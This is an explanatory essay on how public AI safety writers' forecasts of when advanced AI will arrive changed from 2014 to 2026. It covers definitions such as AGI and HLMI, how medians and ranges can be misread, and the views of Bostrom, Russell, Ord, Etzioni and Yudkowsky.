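# How timeline claims in public AI safety writing shifted, 2014 to 2026

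## What a timeline claim says, and how two claims can be compared

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced level, usually one that matches or exceeds human ability. Such forecasts are nearly as old as the field. Shah, Irpan and colleagues collect some early ones in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970, the statistician I. J. Good expected an "intelligent machine" in 1993, give or take ten years.

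A *timeline claim* is a public statement of when some level of AI capability will arrive, given as a date, a range or a probability by a date. Since about 2014, such claims have been part of a public dispute about the danger of AI. Safety advocates, meaning public writers who argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that this calls for action now, have given dates in books, op-eds, essays and talks. Skeptics have answered that such AI is far off, or that its arrival date is the wrong thing to argue about. Many people in the dispute have since changed their dates, a few by decades. To tell who changed first, who changed most and who came closest to what happened, a reader has to know what each person's date referred to and which part of their belief it represented.

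### Why people argue about the date

The argument that advanced AI is dangerous does not depend on when the AI is built. If a machine far more capable than people would be hard to control, that would be true in 2030 or in 2130. The date affects how soon people should act and what they should do.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, linked its priorities to its timelines. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and wrote that without that belief AI risk would probably still be one of the organization's causes but would not rank so high. Dates also affect the choice of safety research. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they concentrate on "anytime" protections,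 which a company could quickly add to its current way of training models, and set aside foundational research that might take many years to produce results. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, applies the same reasoning to careers. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book project keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have, whereas someone sure that such AI was three years away would not start the book.

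Others think plans should not depend on dates at all. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges readers to pick "timeline-robust" work, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development, which the writer thinks makes sense however fast AI progresses. Much of this disagreement is about the downsides of preparing early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), sets out both sides. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, dangerous systems may go into use without safeguards. If it comes in 2050 and governments prepared in the 2020s, they have paid early for expertise and testing capacity that they could use anyway. But hasty rules can favor large firms over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count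 the inventions lost as a result. The exact date matters much more to people who think early preparation has serious downsides than to those who think it has almost none.

### Four capabilities that people date

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves open which work counts and how much of it is "most". Shah and colleagues count only non-physical tasks but require more skill, since a system must match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of them. The forecasting site Metaculus includes robotic abilities in its definition. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, criticizes the Metaculus definition as too strict, because robotics lags behind the rest of AI,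 and also too loose, because a system could meet all the conditions without being able to do most remote jobs. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* that argued the AI of the day already counted as AGI. So one person could say AGI has already arrived while another expects it in the 2030s, even if they agree about what existing systems can do.

*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is a survey term whose definition has changed from survey to survey, so a forecaster could give a different date under each definition without contradiction. In Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of researchers, which Karnofsky relied on in 2016, HLMI meant a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The research group AI Impacts later set a much higher bar. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told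 respondents that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks that inherently require a human, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used the same initials for *human*-level machine intelligence, and set the bar at machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each one.

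The AI Impacts surveys also ask about *full automation of labor*, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though HLMI is about tasks and an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the first AI Impacts survey, where researchers put full automation 122 years away and HLMI 45 years away.

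Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know its cause. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the other question had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have pictured workers actually being replaced, despite the instructions. The gap therefore may not reflect two settled beliefs about two different events. The format of a question also had a large effect. Respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when they were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities.

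Even specialists mix up these wordings. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, although the questionnaire told respondents to disregard deployment. In one passage, they also use Müller and Bostrom's wording of HLMI to describe the 2023 results.

Karnofsky defines *transformative AI* as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky also gives a more detailed test, which AI can meet in any of several ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or over half of world wages, in 2016, at a similar cost to hiring people. Or it could be a technology, such as one for surveillance or weapons, that drives the transition directly. Karnofsky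 meant the term to be looser than AGI or HLMI, because AI with superhuman ability in only a few fields might qualify. Open Philanthropy later admitted that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, partly because it sounds so similar to talk of a "4th industrial revolution". Ord uses the same term for AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

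Whichever of these terms they use, timeline claims can also differ in the stage they date. An AI system with some ability may exist in a laboratory well before companies use it widely, and wide use may come well before any visible effect on wages or productivity. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045, and both could be right.

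### One belief, several dates

A forecaster's belief about when a given capability will arrive is a spread of probability over many years, and a single date describes one feature of that spread. The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the capability has arrived. The *modal date* is the most likely year. A *range* runs between two dates, commonly from the date by which the chance of arrival is 10% to the date by which it is 90%, which makes an 80% range. A *probability by a year* is the chance that the capability arrives no later than that year.

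These features can lie far apart, because the spread is usually lopsided. AI cannot arrive earlier than today, but it can arrive very late or never. Here is an invented forecaster's belief about AGI at the start of 2026:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 12% | 20% |
| 2028 | 10% | 30% |
| 2029 | 8% | 38% |
| 2030 | 7% | 45% |
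| 2031 | 5% | 50% |
| 2032 | 4% | 54% |
| 2033 | 3% | 57% |
| 2034 | 3% | 60% |
| 2035–2040 | 10% | 70% |
| 2041–2060 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2060, or never | 15% | |

This forecaster can believe at the same time that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, that the odds reach 50% in 2031, and that there is an 80% chance of AGI *not* arriving by the end of 2027. A reader who saw "most likely 2027" in one article and "50% by 2031" in a later one would wrongly conclude that the forecaster had pushed the forecast back by four years. Several newspapers made this kind of mistake about real forecasts, as the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

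Real spreads look much like the invented one. Ord reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting early dates. His forecast peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord worries that if a forecast like this is reduced to one year, most people will hear that year as a deadline and take its passing as proof that the forecaster was wrong.

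The average arrival date is a poor substitute for the median. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that anyone who allows some chance that AGI never arrives has no finite average date. They could average over only the cases where it does arrive, but few people who say "two years" have done that, and most probably mean a median.

Advocates and skeptics can also quote different points of one curve without misreporting it. In the 2023 survey the combined forecast for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so a writer who wants to convey urgency can cite 2027 and one who wants to convey calm can cite 2047. For this reason AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points, and offers a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 as a summary of the survey's answers on tasks and occupations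 together. Public writers seldom do this. If someone gave a 10% chance by 2036 in one essay and a median of 2055 in a later one, their view may not have changed, and readers would need the rest of the curve to tell.

### Arrival date and years ahead

People often give a timeline as a length of time, such as "twenty years away". The *arrival date* is the calendar year in which the forecaster expects the capability. *Years ahead* is the arrival date minus the year of the claim. If a writer says "20 years" in 2014 and again in 2024, the years ahead stay the same but the arrival date moves from 2034 to 2044. Another writer who says "2040" both times has not revised anything, though the years ahead have dropped from 26 to 16. From here on, *revision* means a change in the arrival date that the same person or group gives for roughly the same capability.

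Graphs of shrinking timelines often plot the number of years left until the predicted date, which makes the change in forecasts look larger than it is. Sarma and colleagues give a Metaculus median for AGI of about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. The time left fell by about 43 years, from 50 to 7. Six of those years passed between the two forecasts, and the other 37 are from the median moving earlier.

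The opposite pattern is called the "moving horizon". Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about AI made before 2015 and found that many placed its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead. Shah and colleagues cite this as a reason for caution about any particular forecast, while Sarma and colleagues warn that the dataset is limited. A writer who always says "20 years" need not be making a mistake, because someone who thinks AGI has a steady 3.4% chance of arriving each year, whatever has happened so far, will always have a median forecast 20 years ahead.

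A forecast date can also move later simply because time passes without AGI. Suppose the invented forecaster sees 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI or any other news. The forecaster must drop the 20% chance assigned to those two years and scale the remaining 80% up to 100%. Half of that remaining probability falls by the end of 2034, so the new median is three years later than the old one, even though the forecaster has only applied the old belief consistently. When a real writer gives a later date, the change may therefore combine this drift with a response to evidence, which makes it harder to compare how fast people updated.

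### Which writers, and whom the choice leaves out

Identifying a revision requires comparing statements made at different times, so the cases are named public writers who have made at least two datable statements about when advanced AI will come. The cases also include a few writers who have openly refused to give a date, because a refusal is also a position in the dispute and one can check whether the writer stuck to it.

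This leaves out anyone who gave only one date, anyone who changed their mind in private, and nearly everyone who writes in a language other than English. It probably also exaggerates how much people's views change, because a writer whose view has stayed the same since 2015 has little reason to publish it again, while a change of mind is a good subject for an essay.

Timeline claims are likely to be biased toward early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People are more inclined to publish views that they think others do not share, and those who expect AI within a decade write more about it than those who expect it in a century because they are more worried. Publishers probably also prefer alarming predictions. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that expert predictions are biased too, because people who expect fast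 progress are more likely to go into AI research. The size of the effect is uncertain. AI Impacts puts the gap between public statements and surveys at less than a decade on one page and at roughly a decade on another, where it calls its comparison rough and non-rigorous.

Record-keeping can also introduce bias. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a bet on whether, by 2029, a computer will pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. Kapor bet that none would. AI Impacts found that a dataset of AI predictions recorded the bet as a forecast by Kurzweil and had no entry for Kapor.

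## Books and op-eds that argued the risk without a near date, 2014 to 2020

In the best-known books and op-eds of this period on the danger of advanced AI, the writers rarely gave their own dates for when such AI would arrive. Most of the dates came from surveys of researchers, and two of the writers, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, expected advanced AI later than the researchers did. Both still thought the danger deserved work, because learning to control such AI might take decades.

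### The dates in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, did much to bring the subject to general readers. He defines *superintelligence* as an intellect far smarter than the best humans in practically every field. He worries that once machines match people, much more capable ones may follow quickly, and that nobody could correct such a machine if its goals were badly chosen.

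For dates, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) used a survey of 170 people with an interest in AI, which Müller and Bostrom later wrote up in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Under the survey's looser definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers most human professions, the median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

Bostrom thought these answers put too little probability on late dates. A 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, seemed too low to him. He did not give his own figure, so readers cannot work out his median date. The respondents gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty, and Bostrom thought an early arrival was more likely than that.

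Bostrom drew only what he called a weak conclusion from the survey, that HLMI has a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and some real chance of arriving much sooner or much later. He also distrusted such forecasts because the predicted date had kept moving later since the 1940s. He suggested that a date twenty years ahead suits forecasters because it is close enough to get attention but far enough away to allow for breakthroughs nobody can yet describe. Twenty years may also be about the length of a forecaster's remaining career, which limits the risk to their reputation if they are wrong.

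Bostrom wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near. He had two reasons for thinking that the case for concern didn't depend on one. An event that could end human control of the future deserves serious study even if its probability is only moderately small. And the failure of earlier predictions shows that the problem was harder than the pioneers thought, which leaves open how hard it is. Brundage (2015), in his review *Taking superintelligence seriously*, added a third reason, which is that if making highly intelligent AI safe is a very hard problem, research on it makes sense now, even with decades to go. He thought the press kept missing this point, because op-ed writers were trying to rebut Elon Musk, who had warned about AI in 2014, and Bill Gates, who did so in January 2015, by listing things current AI could not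 do.

Bostrom's argument still depends partly on the timeline, because someone who was sure that such AI was five centuries away could reasonably leave the problem to people who will know what the machines look like. But the argument requires only that nobody can be that sure. This is a much weaker premise than a median date of 2040, and the survey easily supports it.

Several early critics disputed what would happen after machines reached human level, so their objections did not depend on when that happened. Brundage reports that the economist Robin Hanson saw no plausible way for one project to outrun the rest of the world, because innovation is spread over many people and places. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that machines might hit a "wall" of growing complexity, as human intelligence perhaps does too.

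The book contains one dated forecast about a specific ability, and the date was too late. Bostrom noted that Go programs had reached strong amateur level by 2012 and were improving by about one rank a year. At that rate, he wrote, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Bostrom had extrapolated the progress of one family of methods, and combining those methods with deep neural networks produced faster progress. One game is weak evidence about human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but most of Bostrom's discussion of timing warned about forecasts that were too early, and this one was too late.

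Bostrom had earlier argued for a nearer date. *How long before superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 2006), first published in 1998, set out the case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, or by about 2033. It compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware, and considered how long the software would take. Making that case is not the same as giving a 50% chance, so it is unclear how much he later revised his view, but he had clearly become less willing to commit to a period. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes him as rarely making concrete predictions. Asked in the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* how long the world had before a machine became superintelligent, he answered "Nobody knows" and recommended thinking about probability spread over many years.

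### An op-ed and an open letter

Two months before *Superintelligence* came out, the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote an op-ed for The Independent with Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They asked whether people were taking AI seriously enough. They placed autonomous weapons in the near term and economic upheaval in the medium term, and discussed superhuman machines under "looking further ahead", without giving a year. They argued that such machines were possible because no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a brain does.

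They came closest to a timeline claim when they wrote that if an alien civilization sent word that it would arrive "in a few decades", people would not simply reply that they would leave the lights on. A reader could take this as a forecast that superhuman AI is a few decades away. It could equally be a point about preparation, since the aliens' date is certain and the writers claimed no such certainty about AI.

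A second 2014 op-ed, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, was more direct. Both writers expected HLMI later than AI scientists tend to, and did not think it likely within two decades. They wanted more research because they thought a good outcome would need several decades of research and coordination, as climate change does.

In January 2015 Tegmark's organization, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), that gave no arrival date. The letter said that AI research was "progressing steadily" and that this made it timely to study how to keep AI beneficial. The institute's own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), instead described "rapid progress". More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including Tegmark, Bostrom, Russell,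 Musk and the philosopher Toby Ord. Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who became prominent critics of warnings about superintelligence, also signed. People with very different timelines could all sign because nothing in the letter depended on a particular timeline.

The research agenda that accompanied the letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), gave the reasoning more explicitly. It noted that researchers' estimates of the chance of success varied widely, but that few would confidently call the chance negligible. It argued that a non-negligible chance was enough to justify a modest investment in safety research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. As an example of how badly experts can misjudge such chances, it cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933.

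The insurance argument supports a modest investment much better than it supports a major sacrifice, such as halting a line of research, where the probability and the date start to matter. In 2015, almost nobody who signed was asking for a major sacrifice.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, disputed Bostrom's evidence in a September 2016 *MIT Technology Review* article headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He objected that Bostrom's main source on arrival dates was a set of surveys, and he had run his own poll to check them.

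Bostrom's survey had a sampling problem. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the list of the most-cited AI researchers. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI, a specialty that might well attract people who expect AGI early. In 2017 Walsh, a computer scientist who had signed the open letter, put the same question to 200 authors from two mainstream AI conferences, and their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061. Readers of a news website gave 2039, close to the 2040 in Bostrom's survey.

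AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) describes Etzioni's poll in detail. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single question to 193 of its fellows, whom it recognizes for long and significant contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied, including, according to Walsh, Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig.

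| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and by that definition 92.5% of the fellows agreed with him. BioEdge, a bioethics newsletter, reported that one of them had commented "Centuries most likely". Etzioni explained why he expected a long wait in an interview the next month, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. Deep learning does very well with huge numbers of labeled examples, such as the 30 million positions AlphaGo learned from, but he thought there was much more to intelligence than that.

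Russell had answered the poll and ticked "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, published a reply, MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They made three main points:

- Bostrom never claimed that superintelligence was imminent, so evidence that it is far off does not touch his argument.
- The two surveys agree. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had put even a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away, so one would expect most of Etzioni's to put superintelligence beyond 25 years too.
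- Etzioni had asked nobody whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

They also asked why a risk more than 25 years away should not count, given that people worry about climate change over the same timescale. In a short response printed below theirs, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and left their remaining differences for time to settle.

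Etzioni was right that mainstream researchers expected advanced AI later than Bostrom's combined figure suggested. In Bostrom's table, the most-cited researchers gave 2050 for a 50% chance, ten years later than the sample as a whole. But Bostrom had already said he leaned later himself, so this correction does little to weaken his argument. Etzioni also inferred "no threat" from "more than 25 years", which the fellows' answers do not support. Russell, one of the people warning about the risk, had himself chosen "more than 25 years".

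The poll did not ask fellows how likely they thought superintelligence was within 25 years, which is the number that matters most to Bostrom's argument. A fellow who saw a 40% chance and one who saw a 1% chance would both have ticked "more than 25 years", yet they disagree a great deal about how urgent the problem is. Walsh also found the two surveys hard to compare, because Etzioni asked about superintelligence rather than HLMI, gave no probability level and offered only four answers.

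The ten-year window closed in March 2026. By then AI outperformed experts on many tasks, but no system was much smarter than the best humans in practically every field, so all 80 fellows were right to reject that answer. The second window runs to 2041, and only six fellows chose it. The early-2026 Metaculus median for AGI, about 2033, falls within it. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, so this does not show that the other 74 were wrong, but fewer people would now call superintelligence by 2041 unforeseeable.

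### Three more books

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) handles dates as Bostrom does, by reporting a survey and then warning readers not to rely on it. At the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, AI researchers had answered an informal poll on when human-level AI would arrive. The median was around the middle of the century, and some guessed hundreds of years or more. Tegmark took the disagreement as the main finding because it meant that nobody knew. He argued that safety research might take decades, so it should start well before anyone is ready to switch on such a system. He called people "techno-skeptics" if they thought superhuman AI was so far off that worrying about it now was silly. His own camp treated its arrival this century as a real possibility, which is a much weaker claim than a mid-century median.

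Tegmark and Etzioni later appeared together on Seattle public radio. KUOW's *Terrified of a future where machines rule?* introduced both as more optimistic than Musk.

Of the three books, Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) comes closest to giving a personal timeline. Russell recounts saying off the record at a January 2015 meeting in Davos that superintelligent AI would probably arrive within his children's lifetime. Within hours a British newspaper ran a story about "sociopathic" robots overrunning humanity within a generation. In the book he estimated about eighty years, or roughly 2100, and called this considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's expectation of human-level AI around mid-century. He thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing, such as real understanding of language, and that faster computers alone would not supply them.

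Russell did not treat the eighty years as safe, because breakthroughs are hard to predict. In their reply to Etzioni, he and Dafoe had already pointed out that Leo Szilard conceived the neutron chain reaction less than 24 hours after Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an IEEE Spectrum article drawn from the book, Russell answered people who said it was too early to worry. He argued that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives, and that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. He also expressed surprise that AI researchers, of all people, had begun to claim that superintelligence was impossible. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) argued that the book was important in large part because a leading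 scientist and textbook author now thought AI safety was worth a book.

Russell's estimate shows that timelines were a poor guide to which side someone took. He was a safety advocate who expected superintelligence around 2100, so like most of the people Etzioni cited against him, he put it more than 25 years away.

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, again relied on a survey. In the passage on AI, which the LessWrong post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces, Ord cites the 2016 AI Impacts survey of more than 300 machine learning researchers. They gave a 10% chance of HLMI, in AI Impacts' stricter sense, by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Ord told readers to treat these figures with care, as a measure of what experts find plausible. On his reading, experts thought AGI was possible within a decade and more likely than not within a century. His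 own main estimate was a 1 in 10 chance that AI with the wrong aims would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which depends little on exactly when in that period AGI arrives.

A date taken from a survey depends on which question the writer quotes. A writer who had quoted the same researchers on full automation of labor would have reported a date 77 years later. The date can also change when the survey is repeated. AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave 2047 for the milestone that Ord had reported as 2061, so a writer who updated the citation would seem to have shortened their timeline by 14 years without changing their mind.

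### Their positions in 2025 and 2026

In his 2026 essay, Ord gives his own estimate of a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. The survey he quoted in 2020 gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. A straight line between those two points implies about a 6% chance in the five years after 2026, given that no such AI had appeared by then. Ord's 20% is more than three times as high.

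Some of that difference may come from the definitions, since the survey's milestone includes every physical task and Ord's does not. Ord also never adopted the survey's curve as his own. He still declines to reduce his view to a single year. He probably assigns more probability to the near term than he once did, but he still spreads the rest over decades.

For Tegmark and Russell, the main change was in what they asked for. The 2015 letter called for more research. In March 2023 both signed another letter from the institute, which asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In the autumn of 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, along with strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed.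 The preamble mentions the coming decade, but as the stated goal of AI companies. Russell, in a comment on signing, likewise cited the developers' own view that what they were building had a significant chance of causing human extinction.

It is hard to see why either man would have moved from funding research to stopping development if he still expected superintelligence around 2100. The home insurance argument of 2015 does not justify a prohibition. But they may also have been responding to the companies' plans or to a lack of progress on safety, so their demand for a pause does not show when they expected superintelligence to arrive.

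Bostrom's 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about when people *should* build superintelligence. He considers only the interests of people now alive, all of whom will die without great advances in medicine, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it in full. In 2014 he wanted readers to think about the problem while it was still far away. He now writes for people who may soon have to choose how long to wait, but he still makes no dated forecast.

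## Eliezer Yudkowsky, who declines to give dates, and Paul Christiano, who gives probabilities

Bostrom avoided dates partly because forecasters had so often named one too early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, avoids them because he thinks nobody can tell that such AI is close, even a few years before it arrives. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who joined the board of its nonprofit in September 2026, also fears losing control of AI, but he publishes probabilities. In 2021, as part of this dispute, the two men gave different odds on one near-term event, and its outcome is now known.

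### Why Yudkowsky expected no agreed warning

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky explains this by saying that people in a group try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but it makes people willing to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

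Yudkowsky argued that every sign that AGI was near would be open to dispute, so people who waited for a clear sign before starting safety work would never start.

Yudkowsky's main historical examples come from flight and nuclear energy. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky concluded that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He added that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, so researchers outside the leading project are even less likely than Wright or Fermi to see a breakthrough coming.

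He also doubted that experts who called AGI distant were using any model of progress. At one conference, after a panel of well-known researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One answer was a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. At the time, programs scored 50% to 60%, and within months one had reached about 70%.

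Two cases in which experts were too pessimistic cannot show how often experts are too pessimistic. Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast was too optimistic, and Yudkowsky conceded that people who called flight decades away had been right while it still was. The cases do support a narrower point, that an expert's feeling that something is far off is weak evidence that it is, but this does not favor an early date. Yudkowsky guessed that before any big invention, the best forecasters said "could be tomorrow, could be decades", whether it was a day or decades away.

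### Experts before and after 2022

Yudkowsky described one way the last years before AGI might go, in a story he called implausibly specific and said he had made up to be concrete. In it, AI begins to meet deep intellectual challenges faster and faster, until even skeptics suggest that AGI might be only 15 years away. Heads of major AI research groups are still writing articles against worrying about it.

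Until 2022, most experts expressed views similar to those of his panel, as Etzioni's poll and the first AI Impacts survey had shown. In 2021, Metaculus forecasters expected AI to meet a strict version of the Olympiad gold-medal challenge in about 2039. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025, though not under those rules.

Experts still underestimated AI progress after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts against progress in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, underestimated it most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd found that readers would have done well to expect in six to 18 months what company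 leaders promised in six. This is consistent with Yudkowsky, who allowed that people can sometimes forecast a year or two ahead and would have expected people at the leading edge to see more than outsiders.

The flood of results arrived in 2026, mostly in mathematics, and people reacted more strongly than in Yudkowsky's story, where skeptics lowered their estimates to 15 years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and that he now expected it by 2030. Yudkowsky was also wrong about the heads of research groups, at least at the leading companies. By September 2026 OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to do all of the company's research within 18 months.

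The central claim, that no sign would produce agreement, has held up much better. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives Olympiad gold as an example of what might have been an alarm, and notes that AI passed earlier candidates, such as chess and Go, without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. The closest thing to an alarm came in November 2026, when METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Many people shortened their timelines within days. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that they should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described this acceleration. If he is right, the report worked partly as a fire alarm does, by making it respectable to act on evidence people already had.

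Even so, it did not bring agreement. Later that month, Patel (2026) hosted Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and so speed up further improvement, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. But both men thought that even Erdil's figure called for a serious plan. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't leave much room for people to agree on what to do while disagreeing about dates.

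### The dates Yudkowsky has implied

Yudkowsky came closest to a public date nine months before the essay, in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan (2017) paid him $100 up front, because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

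Doubling money in thirteen years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that interest rates would stay below that. For Yudkowsky, it worked like a loan that he would not have to repay if the world ended. If he could have borrowed elsewhere at 2% above inflation, the promised $200 was worth about $155 in 2017. At that rate, the deal made financial sense for him only if he put the chance of doom before 2030 at 35% or more.

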